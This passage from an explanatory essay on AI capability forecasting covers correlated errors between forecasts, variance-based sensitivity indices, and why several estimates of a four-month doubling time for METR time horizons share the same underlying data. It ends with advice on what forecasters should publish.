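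How far the forecaster should move depends on whether the forecast is about real ability or METR's published figure. If METR's tasks happen to suit recent models, the estimate of 12 hours overstates real ability, and a forecaster predicting real ability should discount it. But METR will probably measure the next model on many of the same tasks, so the same error will raise that estimate too. For a forecast of the published figure, the error is therefore part of the common component, and the forecaster should move further.

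Revising the shared parameter changes every output that depends on it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. The doubling time explains only part of Kokotajlo's shift, because he also reduced the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each.

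### Which unknown to study first

A variance-based sensitivity index gives the share of an output's variance that comes from one input. For an output Y and an input X, it is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average of Y at a given value of X. The index S is the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned X exactly. To estimate S from stored draws, the forecaster can sort the draws by X, divide them into groups, and average Y within each group. The variance of the group averages, divided by the variance of Y, approximates S.

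Suppose the forecast error at each of ten sites has a variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from an error common to all ten. The common error is multiplied by ten in the total, so it contributes 10² × 0.5 = 50 to the variance. The ten site-specific errors partly cancel and contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5. The common error accounts for half of the variance at each site but 50 ÷ 55, or 91%, of the variance of the total. Each site-specific error accounts for 0.9% of the total's variance.

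| Output | Share from the common component, ρ = 0.1 | Share from the common component, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 10% | 50% |
| Total of 10 sites | 53% | 91% |
| Total of 100 sites | 92% | 99% |
| Ratio of two sites | 0% | 0% |

Research on typical utilisation across the industry would improve a forecast of the total the most, but it would not improve a forecast of the ratio between two sites. A forecaster interested in the ratio would learn more from studying what makes those two sites different. The index assumes that research would reveal an input's exact value, so a cheap study of a less important input may be the better choice if little can be learned about the most important one.

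Measuring one site exactly would also be useful, because it provides evidence about the rest. With ρ at 0.5, the measurement would remove 55% of the variance of the total, far more than the 0.9% that comes from the site's own error. The indices for the ten utilisations therefore add up to much more than 100%. Entering c and each eᵢ as separate inputs avoids this, because they are independent. If the program instead draws the ten utilisations independently, each has an index of 10%, and the forecaster may wrongly conclude that no single unknown is worth much research.

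The same calculation applies to growth forecasts. In the earlier example with eight years of data, error in the estimated trend accounts for 38% of the variance in a five-year forecast and 56% in a ten-year forecast. Better evidence on the past trend can therefore remove a larger share of the variance from the longer forecast.

This index can understate the importance of an input that matters mainly in combination with others. A total-effect index includes those interactions because it measures the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except X. Both indices average over the other inputs, as the reviewer of Davidson's takeoff model wanted, instead of fixing them at their best-guess values.

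### Three estimates of about four months

Agreement between forecasters can be misleading for the same reason as a row of correct intervals. Three organisations give about four months for the doubling time of AI time horizons:

- In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, or 4 months if it includes Claude Mythos Preview. This is AISI's own fit, but to METR's 80% time horizons.
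- The 4 and 4.5 months of the AI Futures Project are two forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time of METR's horizon. They revised them because METR's new task suite showed faster growth, because newly tested models continued that trend, and because they analysed the existing data further.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months" under the heading of outside evidence, and a footnote names METR's measure.

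All three estimates use METR's measurements. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 2.9 months from data since 2024 and 4.3 months from data since 2023, so the start date changes the result more than the choice of organisation does. The agreement between the estimates shows that different analysts can reach similar results from METR's data, but it provides almost no evidence about whether those data measure the right thing.

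Suppose three estimates of four months each have a 90% interval of 3.0 to 5.3 months, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because they use the same data. By the earlier formula for the effective number of units, the three count as 1.07 independent estimates, and the interval for their average is still about 3.0 to 5.3 months. If a forecaster treated them as independent, the interval would narrow to between 3.4 and 4.7 months.

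METR's old and new task suites overlap in a similar way, since 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite come from the old one, though METR revised some of them. The new suite's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 falls within the old suite's interval, but METR points out that this interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give.

Some errors in METR's data would change the time horizons but have little effect on the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with uncertain human task times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test from the data whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. That bias could change the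 doubling time, as could the uneven relation between human time and difficulty for AI that Nguyen and Fithian found. Either would affect all three estimates of four months.

Estimates from other tasks provide further evidence about the doubling time. AISI's own cybersecurity tasks gave 4.7 months in February 2026, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But AISI's estimate three months earlier had been 8 months, and two later models performed well above both trends. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to cybersecurity, tested it with ten professionals, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Both studies still measure difficulty by human time, as METR does, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more.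 They support a doubling time of roughly four to six months, but not four months in particular.

Data from real work are less comparable to METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The difference between the two groups implies that doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October. Given these ratios, the gains correspond to a time horizon that doubles every 2.5 to 4.6 months. This conversion is rough and assumes that the mix of tasks stayed the same.

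The same figures put the 50% horizon in October at about two hours, compared with METR's "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. This pattern would fit an error that shifts the level of every model's horizon, such as one caused by testing on tasks that are tidier than real work. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that growth differs too. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's data therefore support METR's growth rate better at 50% success than at 80%.

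Forecasters can also reduce their dependence on METR by using other kinds of evidence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up people's work. Estimates based on revenue have their own errors, for example when prices change, but a fault in METR's tasks wouldn't affect them.

### What forecasters should publish

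A table of joint samples is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can't combine or update forecasts from marginal intervals alone. The table has a row for each simulated world and a column for each output and each shared input. Readers can calculate any total or ratio row by row, and update the forecast by keeping the rows that match new data.

If that isn't practical, the forecaster can publish the medians and the covariance matrix of the outputs' logarithms. For ten outputs, the matrix contains 55 distinct numbers. The medians and matrix are enough for roughly log-normal outputs, but not for threshold counts, where two forecasts with the same covariances can give very different probabilities that no model passes the threshold.

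To see how one forecaster's results depend on another's, readers need a list of the shared inputs, because joint samples from one forecaster don't show this. The list should give each input's source and distribution, the outputs that use it, and whether the program draws it once per simulated world, once per year or once per unit. It should also name the observations the forecaster has already used to set each input, so that nobody counts them again as new evidence.

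For example, suppose two groups forecast the capacity of two equally large companies, each with a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way. Both forecasts use the same uncertain chip price, which accounts for 60% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. The correct 90% interval is a factor of about 1.44 either way for both the total and the ratio of the two capacities. A reader who didn't know the forecasts shared a chip price would get 1.33 for the total and 1.77 for the ratio. If each group publishes a table of joint samples of chip price and capacity, the reader can sort both tables by chip price and combine rows with similar prices.

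The forecaster should also report the results with each shared input fixed at low, central and high values. In the data centre example with ρ at 0.5, fixing the industry's median utilisation at 30%, 35% and 40% gives totals of about 305,000, 355,000 and 406,000 H100s at full rated speed, each within about ±9%. Readers who disagree with the forecaster about typical utilisation can then use the result that matches their view.

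Some forecasters already publish much of this. METR and Epoch AI have released their code, so others can rerun Epoch AI's chip estimates and store the joint draws. The AI Futures Project lets readers enter their own parameter values on its website.

Kumar and Manning also report their counts with one input changed at a time. Their results for GATE's training split are identical in every cell to their results for k between 0.7 and 0.9, which is probably a copying mistake. Readers therefore can't tell which change produced the median of 221 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They could find out by rerunning the simulation with each change separately.
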